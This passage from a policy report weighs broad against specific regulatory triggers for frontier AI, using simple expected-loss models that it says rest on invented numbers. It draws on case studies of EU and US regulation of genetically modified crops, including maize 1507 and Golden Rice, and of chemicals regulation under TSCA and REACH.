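Supporters of all four positions accept that a rule can be too strict or too lax. They disagree about how often each mistake would happen, how much harm it would do, and whether a strict rule would last long enough to help. These are partly questions of fact, and simple arithmetic shows which facts matter most.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator assessing a new AI model can make two errors, which are blocking a harmless model and permitting a disastrous one. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, analyses AI regulation in terms of the losses from each error. Under the *innovation principle*, governments should consider how their rules affect innovation, and its supporters often present it as a rival to precaution. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible,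 because both require the regulator to count all the losses from both errors. The regulator should block a model if the expected loss from wrongly permitting it is much higher than from wrongly blocking it, permit it if the reverse is true, and otherwise wait and monitor.

Suppose blocking a harmless model costs $1 billion and permitting a dangerous one costs $1 trillion. Without further evidence, the regulator should block any model with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous.

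Suppose a safety test fails 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If a model starts with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, passing the test reduces that chance to about 0.06%, and the regulator should permit it. Failing raises the chance to about 4%, and the regulator should block it, so it makes sense to wait for the result. But if the model starts with a 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance is still about 0.6% after a pass, and the regulator should block it whatever the result.

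If dangerous and harmless models failed the test equally often, it would be useless, and the decision would depend only on the initial guess and the two costs. Two people who differed slightly on these could then disagree about whether to permit or ban the model.

Kaivanto thinks a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies try out a product on a small scale under supervision, can help regulators learn how bad the errors would be. But Kaivanto considers sandboxes unsuitable for general-purpose models, because nobody can credibly determine how bad errors would be for a product with so many possible uses.

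When legislators choose what triggers a rule, they risk the same two errors, covering too much or too little. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes both errors in the high-risk category of the EU's proposed AI Act.

The losses from the two errors may also grow at different rates. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in some complex systems the losses from waiting multiply, while those from acting early only add up. If a harm doubled every month, a six-month delay would make it 64 times as large, while six months of extra safety testing would cost six times as much as one month. This is a good argument for acting early against harms that spread, such as a pandemic, but a weaker one for harms that grow slowly or that companies can easily reverse.

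### Comparing two rules

A legislature has to choose a rule that will govern many such decisions and still be in force when the danger arrives. The following comparison is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if there are no rules, and *L* the cost of that catastrophe. The other quantities differ between the two rules:

| | General rule | Specific rule |
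|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk it removes while in force | *g* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.4 |
| Chance that it is still in force when the danger arrives | *q* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
| Cost, including the value of harmless activity it prevents | *G* | *S* |

A rule that a government has postponed or stopped enforcing counts as no longer in force. The general rule removes more of the risk because it covers hazards that nobody has listed, but it is less likely to last because it burdens more companies.

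The general rule prevents an expected loss of *pLgq* and the specific rule prevents *pLsr*. The general rule is therefore better when

*pL*(*gq* − *sr*) > *G* − *S*.

Suppose *p* is 1% and *L* is $10 trillion, so *pL* is $100 billion. The general rule removes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the expected loss, worth $30 billion. The specific rule removes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, worth $32 billion. The general rule gives slightly less protection, even though it is much stronger while it lasts. It would be the worse choice even if both rules cost the same.

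If *q* rises to 0.9, the general rule removes 54% of the expected loss, or $54 billion. It is then worth choosing if it costs no more than $22 billion extra.

The $10 trillion figure is modest for a catastrophe. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so $10 trillion is equivalent to about a million deaths. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US economic output per head, according to *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025). Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, or roughly $290 billion for the United States, is worthwhile in most scenarios, even without counting future generations. The main exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

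Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to guard against catastrophes than governments do now. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### When the stakes are very high

Suppose the general rule costs $10 billion more than the specific one and the other numbers stay the same. The table shows how likely the general rule must be to last for it to be the better choice.

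| Cost of the catastrophe (*L*) | Equivalent deaths at $10 million each | Value of *q* above which the general rule is better |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | None, because the extra cost is too high |
| $10 trillion | 1 million | 70% |
| $100 trillion | 10 million | 55% |
| $1,000 trillion | 100 million | 53.5% |

As *L* grows, the extra $10 billion matters less, but the required value of *q* never falls below about 53%. If *q* is lower than that, the general rule protects less than the specific one, and a larger catastrophe makes the difference more serious. Backlash therefore matters even when a rule's direct cost is trivial, because backlash removes protection.

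Complaints from industry matter if they lead to repeal. A repealed rule prevents neither the worst case nor ruin, so someone who accepts maximin or the ruin argument has the same reason to care about repeal. Supporters of precaution sometimes treat these complaints as unimportant compared with human survival, and they may be right about the money.

Cost and durability also affect each other. Suppose an extra $10 billion in compliance costs turns enough companies against the general rule to reduce *q* by 0.1. With *pL* at $100 billion, the lost protection adds $6 billion to the rule's cost. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the lost protection would be worth $60 billion, six times the extra compliance cost.

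The model also shows that people can disagree widely about the chance of disaster and still choose the same rule. Jones uses a baseline risk of 1%, but cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The AI Futures Project's worked example uses 75% if development proceeds at full speed. If the two rules cost the same, *p* doesn't affect which is better. A higher *p* only makes the choice more important and makes it easier to justify the more protective rule when it costs more.

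### Combining rules, and reducing the danger directly

A legislature could also pass both rules, and some people recommend a general duty with specific rules beneath it. Suppose the two are separate laws, the general rule covers everything the specific one does, and repealing one doesn't affect the other. Half the time, the general rule survives and removes 60% of the risk. In the other half, the specific rule has an 80% chance of surviving and removing 40%. Together they remove 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46 of the expected loss, much more than either does alone.

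The advantage disappears if one political fight ends both rules. If the two rules were parts of a single law with a 50% chance of survival, they would remove only 0.30. Separate laws might not be fully independent, because the same election could lead to the repeal of both. An analysis of congressional repeals from 1877 to 2012, published by LSE (2015), found that repeals increase when the majority party is ideologically unified and has returned to power after a long time in the minority. A new majority of that kind might repeal a narrow AI law as readily as a broad one.

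But winning office does not guarantee repeal. Ragusa notes in *Undoing Past Policies* that after every presidential election, the new majority has a list of earlier policies it wants to reverse, but treats its success in Congress as an open question.

People who favour resilience would rather reduce *p* or *L* directly, for example by screening DNA orders or producing vaccines faster. If these measures halved the expected loss to $50 billion, the extra cost justified for the general rule with a 90% chance of lasting would fall from $22 billion to $11 billion. Investing in resilience weakens the case for paying much more for a broad rule, but not for making the chosen rule durable, whichever it is.

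### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison treats the choice as permanent, but governments can change a rule as they learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from developing or deploying a technology further, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time. Further development or deployment may make a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw, while waiting delays its benefits.

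They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how much a company can scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their model, this gives society the best guaranteed outcome whatever the company privately knows, and even if the company would suffer less than society from a disaster. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a good reason to abandon partway. But their regulator cares only about society's welfare, so the result doesn't show that a speed limit would survive a hostile new government.

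The effect of a delay also depends on how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

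In Gan's main scenario, the company would have to devote all its computing power to safety research for at least 17 months to make its final model safe enough. It has 30 months in total, and would need much of that time to develop the model. It could meet both the safety and time limits only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. One policy in the model reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The values of *g* and *s* are also invented rather than measured.

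Foreign developers could also change the answer. A domestic rule removes less of the total risk if they would cause some of the catastrophes. This would reduce *g* and *s* equally if both rules left the same foreign developers untouched. But if a broad rule drove more development abroad, *g* would fall further than *s*, and the specific rule would look better.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a broad rule postponed by one year a medical AI system that would have saved 2,200 people in that time. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $22 billion, enough to cancel the general rule's advantage even when *q* is 0.9. Jones notes an earlier finding that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. The conclusion that direct cost hardly matters when *L* is vast therefore holds only if the benefits lost to the rule are much smaller than the losses from the catastrophe.

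The comparison also ignores what would happen if a government passed neither rule. According to *How long do policy changes matter*, the value of a policy depends on whether it is later repealed and whether it would have passed anyway. If a near miss would have persuaded Congress to pass a frontier AI law two years later, passing it now gains only two years of protection, though those could be the years when the law is needed.

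Finally, nobody can measure *p*. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that even advanced methods in cyberinsurance rely almost entirely on observed data such as insurance claims, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Asking how rules work in practice is more useful, because governments have regulated dangerous technologies for decades.

### Five questions for the evidence

- How much does a broad trigger cost? Delaying or preventing harmless activity raises *G*, and may lower *q* by provoking a backlash.
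- How much danger does a narrow trigger miss? The more hazards fall outside it, the lower *s* is.
- What does licensing buy? Making developers prove safety before they proceed could raise *g*, but it could also add a lot to the cost without preventing many accidents.
- How long do rules last? The answer determines *q* and *r*, and a broad rule isn't necessarily the first to go.
- Can anyone detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm? If not, both *g* and *s* could be low, because neither a licensing agency nor a frontier developer would know which systems to stop.

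## Genetically modified crops: what a broad trigger cost and how it was narrowed

Since 1990, European law has required developers of genetically modified crops to wait for approval because of the method they used, however small the change to the plant. The United States began growing such crops commercially in the mid-1990s under older laws on pests, pesticides and food. Comparing the two gives some idea of the burdens a broad trigger creates and how long it lasts. The comparison is imperfect because Europeans and Americans also differed in how much they trusted their food regulators.

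### One maize in two systems

The 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided US oversight of biotechnology among three existing agencies. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a modified plant could become a pest, the EPA regulates any pesticide the plant produces, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at food safety. Regulators were meant to judge the product rather than the technique used to make it. But the Department of Agriculture's rules applied to "certain genetically engineered organisms", so technique still partly determined which plants it examined.

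Maize 1507 went through both systems. Two seed companies, Pioneer Hi-Bred and Mycogen, gave it a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to some moth larvae, and made it tolerant of the weedkiller glufosinate. They petitioned the Department of Agriculture in May 2000, and nobody commented during the first 60-day consultation. The department stopped regulating the maize thirteen months later, on 14 June 2001, according to the Federal Register's *Mycogen c/o Dow and Pioneer; Availability of Determination of Nonregulated Status* (2001). The FDA had finished its consultation with the companies on 18 May, as its *Biotechnology Consultation Agency Response Letter BNF No. 000073* (2001) shows, and the EPA (2001) registered the maize that same day.

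The EPA set its approval to expire on 30 September 2001 so that any new conditions from its review of all insect-killing maize and cotton would apply to this maize too. The agency then renewed the approval. Mycogen's *Corn Containing Herculex I Successfully Reregistered* told customers that seed would be available for the 2002 season, that companies had to monitor effects on wildlife, and that the maize would need another evaluation in 2008.

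In July 2001, Pioneer applied to grow the same maize in the EU. Under the crop directive, one country's authority assesses an application, and other countries' authorities can object. If any do, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives a scientific opinion, the European Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. At the time, a draft with no qualified majority for or against it went to ministers in the Council. If they could not decide within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt the draft. The dates up to 2013 in the table come from the EU General Court's *Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc. v European Commission* (2013).

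| Date | Maize 1507 in the EU |
|---|---|
| July 2001 | Pioneer applies in Spain |
| August 2003 | Spain's authority finds no scientific evidence of a risk, but other countries object |
| January 2005 | EFSA finds no evidence of likely harm, and confirms this in 2006 and 2008 |
| February 2009 | National representatives vote, with no qualified majority for or against |
| September 2013 | The General Court rules that the Commission unlawfully failed to act |
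| January 2014 | The European Parliament votes 385 to 200 against approval |
| February 2014 | Nineteen governments oppose the maize, too few for a qualified majority against it |
| 2017 | The application to grow it is still pending |

The directive allowed 120 days for the final decision, not counting limited time for scientific advice. Even by the Commission's own count, that deadline passed in March 2007. Meanwhile, the EU let companies import the maize, so European farmers could feed maize 1507 to their animals but not grow it. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2452* (2017) required some of these products to carry a label making clear that they were not for cultivation.

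Some of the extra scrutiny was useful. EFSA's opinions of 2011 and 2012 led the Commission to ask Pioneer for measures to protect non-pest moths and butterflies, according to ARC2020. According to a parliamentary question published by the European Parliament (2013), EFSA admitted it had not considered the risks of the maize's tolerance to weedkillers. The question alleged that Pioneer had refused to revise its application, but ARC2020 reported that the company had promised to work on it. These improvements explain only part of the delay. For example, the Commission did not ask EFSA for any new advice between the vote in February 2009 and Pioneer's formal demand for action that December.

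### A freeze that nobody enacted

Maize 1507 entered the European approval system during a freeze. The EU approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no legislature had voted for a halt. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and the Commission stopped moving applications forward.

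The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006, its panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". It also found that several countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, and it left the EU free to require approval as long as the EU made decisions. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* (2025), overstate the ruling when they summarise it as a conclusion that no evidence supported the EU's claims of risk.

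The EU still struggled to make authorisation decisions. A qualified majority now requires 55% of member states with at least 65% of the population, so a few large countries can prevent approval by abstaining. Since 2000, the EU has approved only one new modified crop for cultivation, a potato. BASF, its developer, waited 13 years for permission and gave up after two years of limited production. Mampuys (2021), in *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations*, blames the design of the procedure and wants decisions to become openly political again. That diagnosis fits maize 1507, because repeated scientific opinions could not settle the governments' actual disagreement.

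In 2015, the EU let member states ban the growing of an approved crop without giving a scientific reason. Until then they had needed one, and EFSA had found every justification it received for a national ban scientifically unfounded, according to a Commission memo published by EUbusiness. Fifteen countries and four regions opted out.

A broad rule can last for years even when it is expensive. The EU's did, and for years governments made it stricter. One likely reason is that few of the people it harmed were well placed to complain. Foreign seed companies don't vote in European elections, and a breeder who never started a project has no product to campaign for. AI may be different, because voters in many countries already use it and might notice if a law took it away.

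### What approval cost

Lubieniechi and colleagues put the worldwide regulatory cost of one modified crop at more than $100 million. Their figure comes from a survey for CropLife, the trade association of pesticide and seed companies. The survey also counted what companies spent on discovering and developing a new trait, so the cost of regulation alone must be lower. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026), estimate that complying with EU law often brings development costs of "several tens of millions of euros". Even that would exceed the annual revenue of Quill, the imaginary virology company with thirty employees.

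Costs on this scale favour big companies. Multinationals developed about 90% of the modified crops that Argentina approved. By 2019, four crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and canola) covered more than 98% of the land planted with modified varieties. Miller (2023) likewise argues that large agricultural companies can afford to comply with US rules for major grains, while universities and small firms cannot. Miller adds that few organisations will invest in subsistence crops for poor countries.

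But a product-based trigger did not solve this problem. Canada regulates plants with new traits whatever technique the breeder used, yet multinationals developed 89% of the 147 plants it approved, and public breeders developed only one. The amount of evidence regulators demand probably matters at least as much as the trigger. A frontier AI law with a well-chosen threshold could likewise shut out small developers if those above it had to pay for years of testing.

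Argentina offers better evidence for narrowing the trigger. In 2015, it decided to treat a gene-edited product as conventional if it contained no new combination of genetic material. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place and often leaves no foreign DNA behind. Local small companies and public researchers accounted for 59% of the products assessed under this policy up to 2020, compared with 8% of modified organisms approved since 1996. Multinationals' share was 9%, compared with 90%. Part of the difference must come from the technology, because gene editing is cheaper and easier than older methods. The comparison is also between fully approved products and products that officials judged not to need approval, some of which may never be sold.

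The record for animals is more extreme. Scientists reported the first genetically engineered livestock in 1985, but by late 2024 regulators worldwide had approved only two engineered animals for food, a fast-growing salmon and a pig that lacks a substance some people are allergic to. The United States regulates deliberate genetic changes in animals under its veterinary drug law, so its trigger for animals also depends on technique. Lubieniechi and colleagues describe a Norwegian project to edit farmed salmon to make them infertile. Farmed salmon already escape and breed with wild ones, and infertile fish would have stopped the interbreeding. Norway judged it too risky to grow the offspring of edited fish in net pens because some might escape. This is an example of Sunstein's objection that precaution can block the remedy for a risk people already face.

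### Golden Rice

The largest claim about the harm from delay concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) tried to measure what India lost by not approving the rice.

Wesseler and Zilberman used a *real option* model, which places a value on being able to decide later. Approving a crop is hard to reverse, so a government may sensibly wait for more information even if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. They calculated that, to justify India's delay, the costs must have seemed to be at least $199 million a year for about a decade. India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over that period.

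The $199 million is therefore an inference about how the government saw the risks, not an observed cost. The estimate of lost life also depends on the assumption that the rice was ready and that people would have eaten it. The version announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Greenpeace has called Golden Rice a "failure" because it did nothing for vitamin A deficiency in almost 20 years of development. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, blames that failure almost entirely on opposition to modified food, according to Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity*.

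Critics also point out that governments can provide vitamin A in other ways. In a reply, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) argued that these alternatives would be expensive. They stood by their conclusion that "misguided regulations" had caused the loss of "millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars", and said that opposition to the technology was the main reason for the regulatory delay in India.

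The 1.4 million figure is best read as the loss from the delay if the rice had worked as its supporters hoped. Even a tenth of that loss would be 140,000 years of healthy life, more harm than anyone has shown a modified crop to have caused. The loss can't be attributed to EU law alone, since India made its own decision, though Lubieniechi and colleagues say the European approach had far-reaching effects in Africa and Asia.

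### What the caution protected

In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence on genetically modified crops. Lubieniechi and colleagues report that the review found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. Lubieniechi and colleagues don't mention that the National Academies considered weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkillers a serious problem for farmers.

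The review covered only crops that had reached the market, so their good safety record doesn't prove that testing was unnecessary. In the 1990s, Pioneer abandoned a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene after tests showed that it could cause reactions in people with nut allergies. Those tests looked for a specific, well-understood hazard and didn't require a twelve-year approval process. The safety record also doesn't refute Taleb and colleagues' argument about modified crops, because they worry about a rare disaster that might not occur within thirty years.

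Defenders of precaution think supporters of gene editing exaggerate its precision. In *The role of the precautionary principle*, van der Sluijs says it is invalid to assume that gene editing is precise and predictable, and warns that even thorough risk assessments cannot guarantee control over damage. Precaution also protected interests that a safety review doesn't measure, by letting people who objected to modified food avoid it and helping organic farmers keep modified plants out of their fields.

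These benefits are real, but labelling and separation rules could have provided most of them without delaying maize 1507 for sixteen years. It is hard to find a health or environmental harm that Americans suffered and Europeans avoided because of the longer wait. In the simple model's terms, the EU gave up a lot for extra strictness that seems to have removed little additional risk.

### Whether the law caused the fear

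Neither a special law nor a clear label was enough to put British shoppers off an early modified food, although Marchant argues that special rules stigmatize a technology and make people afraid of it. The EU adopted its first directive on modified organisms in 1990, well before most Europeans had heard of modified food, so the law could already have made them wary. But when two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes in 1996, it sold well for a couple of years.

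Other events explain the timing better. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe, ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Shipments of modified American soybeans began arriving in Europe later that year. Lubieniechi and colleagues, who oppose the EU's rules as disproportionate, agree that food safety failures and campaigns by environmental groups came before the rules.

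Mohorčich (2018) found that adoption of genetically modified food was hurt by people's view of food companies as secretive and aggressive. The companies saw their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, so the public's reaction largely surprised them.

Stricter laws probably helped keep public fear of modified food alive, because shoppers had few chances to buy it and find that it did them no harm. This effect may now have faded. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) cites a Commission survey in which very few Europeans feared modified organisms, and notes that Europeans almost never encounter them in their food.

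### How the EU narrowed its trigger

Gene editing made the old trigger much harder to defend. The 2001 directive exempts the long-used practice of causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals. In 2018, in a case brought by a French farmers' union, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer methods of causing mutations. Breeders could therefore sell a plant with many random mutations from radiation without approval under the directive, but needed full authorisation for one in which gene editing had deleted a single DNA letter.

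A plant with a single deletion might not have been able to get approval, because applicants had to supply a way to detect and identify their modified plant, and no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA. In 2021, the Commission concluded that the law was not fit for regulating some of these plants. Lubieniechi and colleagues still expected no clarity for most of the decade, partly because they saw no sign that Denmark, which was about to chair the Council, would support a change. Denmark then brokered a deal to change the law.

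The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), numbered 2026/1388, covers plants that developers make by editing a plant's DNA or by adding genetic material from another plant it could be crossed with, and divides them into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Those that could occur naturally or through conventional breeding, within set limits | All other plants under the regulation |
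| What the developer must show | That the plant meets the criteria | That the plant is safe, with the evidence required depending on its risks |
| Label | On seed only | On seed and food |
| Can a country opt out of growing it? | No | Yes |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

For category 1, an edit may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number. No more than three such changes may be in the part of a gene that codes for a protein. A plant may have up to 20 modifications for each copy of its genome, so a plant with two copies could have 40. A plant within these limits still does not qualify if the developer intended it to tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide.

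These exclusions depend on what a plant does, which makes them closer to a product-based rule than the limits on edits are. But they apply only to plants made with the new techniques, so they do not cover a conventionally bred plant that tolerates weedkillers. The reform would not help maize 1507, because its bacterial gene keeps it under the old law. The insecticide it produces and its tolerance to glufosinate would have excluded it from category 1 anyway.

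The regulation will apply from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the court's ruling. It lets the Commission update the limits as science advances, unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's frontier AI law has no process as quick, because officials can only recommend a new compute threshold to the legislature.

Category 2 plants still need authorisation, and authorities can apply ordinary food safety and environmental liability law to category 1 plants. Friends of the Earth Europe therefore went too far when it said, in a statement published as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), that the new plants would escape all safety checks, tracing and labelling, and that nobody could be held accountable for harm. But officials checking whether a plant belongs in category 1 do not assess its risks, and without a detection test they might struggle to trace harm to it. The public database and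 labelled seed will help only as long as everyone along the supply chain keeps good records.

Friends of the Earth also fears that a few large companies will use patents to control traits that occur in nature. Van der Sluijs thinks it inconsistent to call a plant the same as a conventional one and also let a company patent it. But a plant can be new enough to patent and still be as safe as a conventional one, because a new invention may carry only familiar risks. The worry about market power is more serious, since cheaper approval was supposed to help small breeders and expensive patents could shut them out again.

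Testbiotech (2026), a German group critical of genetic engineering, fears that rivalry between the United States, China and the EU will lead governments to accept risks for strategic reasons. The concern is reasonable, because competitiveness is among the regulation's stated aims and the EU loosened its AI Act in the same summer. But the case for exempting some edited plants was strong even without the rivalry. Verfassungsblog reports the opposite criticism, that the exemption is too narrow to attract much investment. It also says the limits have a thin scientific basis, and nothing suggests that a plant with 21 new DNA letters is more dangerous than one with 20.

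### From crops to AI models

Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* presents modified crops as a "precautionary tale" for AI governance. The abstract describes a technology that most scientists and policy elites considered safe and hugely promising, while some people warned that careless or malicious uses "could cause planet-wide catastrophes". That description fits both modified crops and AI. The crop companies' experience suggests that promising to feed the world or cure diseases won't protect developers from public rejection if people distrust them. An AI accident followed by false reassurance could turn the public against AI, as mad cow disease turned it against modified food, regardless of the law at the time.

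The European procedure also shows why a licensing system for frontier AI would need a deadline for decisions and a clear rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Pioneer could satisfy the scientists and still get no answer, because governments could withhold a decision without having to justify a refusal. Automatic approval would be dangerous for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but if the application were automatically refused with written reasons, the developer would at least know what to fix and a court would have something to review.

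A broad rule also needs a way to become narrower. In 1992, the European consumers' organisation told the Commission that some products might deserve a faster procedure once regulators had experience assessing them, but Europe took 34 years to adopt one. The EPA's temporary approval of maize 1507 shows a quicker way to learn, because it let farmers plant the crop while the agency collected evidence and kept the power to change the conditions. This approach works when early harm is likely to be small and reversible, and nobody can assume that about a frontier model.

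The crop analogy is weakest on the choice between regulating the process and regulating the product. The EU could move towards a product-based trigger because scientists can read a plant's DNA, compare it with familiar varieties and grow the plant in a field. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do, and there is no long record of safe "conventional" models to compare it with. In AI, training compute is often easier to check than a model's properties. The crop exclusions also depend on which traits the developer intended to create, but a company that trains a general-purpose model may never intend it to help with a biological weapon, and may not discover that it can until someone asks it for that help.

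## Chemicals: whether lists of known hazards miss the next one

European crop law held back plants that turned out to be about as safe as ordinary ones. Chemicals law has more often failed by covering too little. Regulators spend years building a case against one substance, and by the time they restrict it, manufacturers have switched to a close relative that the restriction doesn't cover. Similarly, a rule written for today's most dangerous AI model could fail to cover its successor.

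### A regulator that had to prove danger

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the US market when the EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979 under TSCA, the US chemicals law. The act itself banned one group, the insulating fluids known as PCBs, but companies could keep selling nearly everything else without new tests. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production but did not have to test it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data.

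The EPA could order tests only if it first showed that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people came into contact with it. Showing a risk often required the data that the tests would have produced. By the GAO's count, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, including PCBs.

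Asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer, was another of the five. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The agency had estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That averages roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, but the cost per life varied widely between products. For pipes, shingles and roof coatings, the court put the cost at $200 million to $300 million to save about seven people.

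The act also required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. The court ruled that the agency should have assessed milder options, such as warning labels, before choosing a ban. It also criticised the EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes. Plastic pipes might expose workers to another carcinogen, and cars with asbestos-free brakes might take longer to stop. This criticism was fair, but a regulator that has to study every milder option and every substitute may never finish. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under this power until 2019.

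By then, Congress's 2016 amendments had removed the "least burdensome" requirement and let the EPA order tests without first showing a risk. In March 2024, 33 years after the court's decision, the EPA banned the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. The amendments also required the EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way, each normally lasting up to three years. Running 20 at a time means finishing only about seven a year, so most of the old chemicals will never be evaluated.

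### What Europe's demand for data produced

The European Union adopted REACH in 2006 to put most of this work on companies, under the rule of "no data, no market". The regulation has four parts:

- **Registration.** Above the one-tonne threshold, companies must submit more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, which may mean longer and more expensive animal studies.
- **Evaluation.** The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks a sample of the files, and national authorities investigate substances that worry them.
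- **Authorisation.** For some very hazardous substances, companies need permission for each use after a set date.
- **Restriction.** The EU limits or bans a substance, either completely or in particular products.

REACH therefore collects information generally but is much more selective about what it forbids. The authorisation list has 59 entries. The European Commission also has a programme to restrict the most harmful substances. By July 2026 it had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, and six more were in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Campaigners think this is slow. EEB's *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice*, which describes a review by two environmental groups, reports that nearly two-thirds of the programme's 22 files are effectively frozen.

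| | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Substances registered by the last deadline for existing ones, in 2018 | About 21,500 | ECHA |
| Forecast cost of REACH to the chemical industry and its customers | €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years | European Commission, 2003 |
| Forecast health benefit of REACH | About €50 billion over 30 years | European Commission, 2003 |
| Cost of restrictions proposed from 2016 to 2020 | About €0.5 billion a year | ECHA, 2021 |
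| Benefit of those restrictions | About €2.1 billion a year | ECHA, 2021 |

The Commission's forecast of benefits was little more than an illustration, because it assumed that REACH would prevent a tenth of the disease that chemicals cause. ECHA's figures are more useful, though the agency was judging a system it helps to run. They cover only restrictions, the part of REACH most like a set of targeted rules, so the best evidence that REACH is worth its cost comes from that part. The value of registration is harder to measure, because registration produces data, which prevents harm only if somebody acts on it.

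The data also has gaps, because REACH mostly considers one substance at a time (Lorusso, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, 2026). Suppose a river contains ten chemicals that harm fish in the same way, each at a fifth of its safe level. Each passes its own assessment, but together they amount to twice the safe dose. Some chemists want regulators to treat the total safe dose as a "risk cup" and give each chemical a share of it (The Brussels Times, *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor*, 2026).

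### How a replacement escapes

Manufacturers used bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastic, the linings of food cans and till receipts. BPA can act like oestrogen in the body, and studies linked it to hormonal effects. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011, and in 2016 adopted a strict limit on BPA in receipt paper, to take effect in January 2020.

A paper maker that has to give up BPA wants a substitute that works in the same machines at a similar price, and the easiest choice is a molecule that closely resembles BPA. Bisphenol S (BPS) has the same two rings of atoms with a different link between them. The limit on BPA didn't mention BPS, so companies could use it freely, and ECHA found that the amount of BPS-coated paper on the European market roughly doubled between 2016 and 2017.

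A chemical similar enough to another to replace it is also likely to have the same side effects. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of BPS and another replacement, bisphenol F, and found that both had hormonal effects about as strong as BPA's. Their review appeared a year before the EU adopted its limit on BPA in receipts. But the EU did not list BPS as a substance of very high concern until January 2023, and listing a substance doesn't ban it. Regulators had to build a new case against BPS even though scientists already suspected it was harmful.

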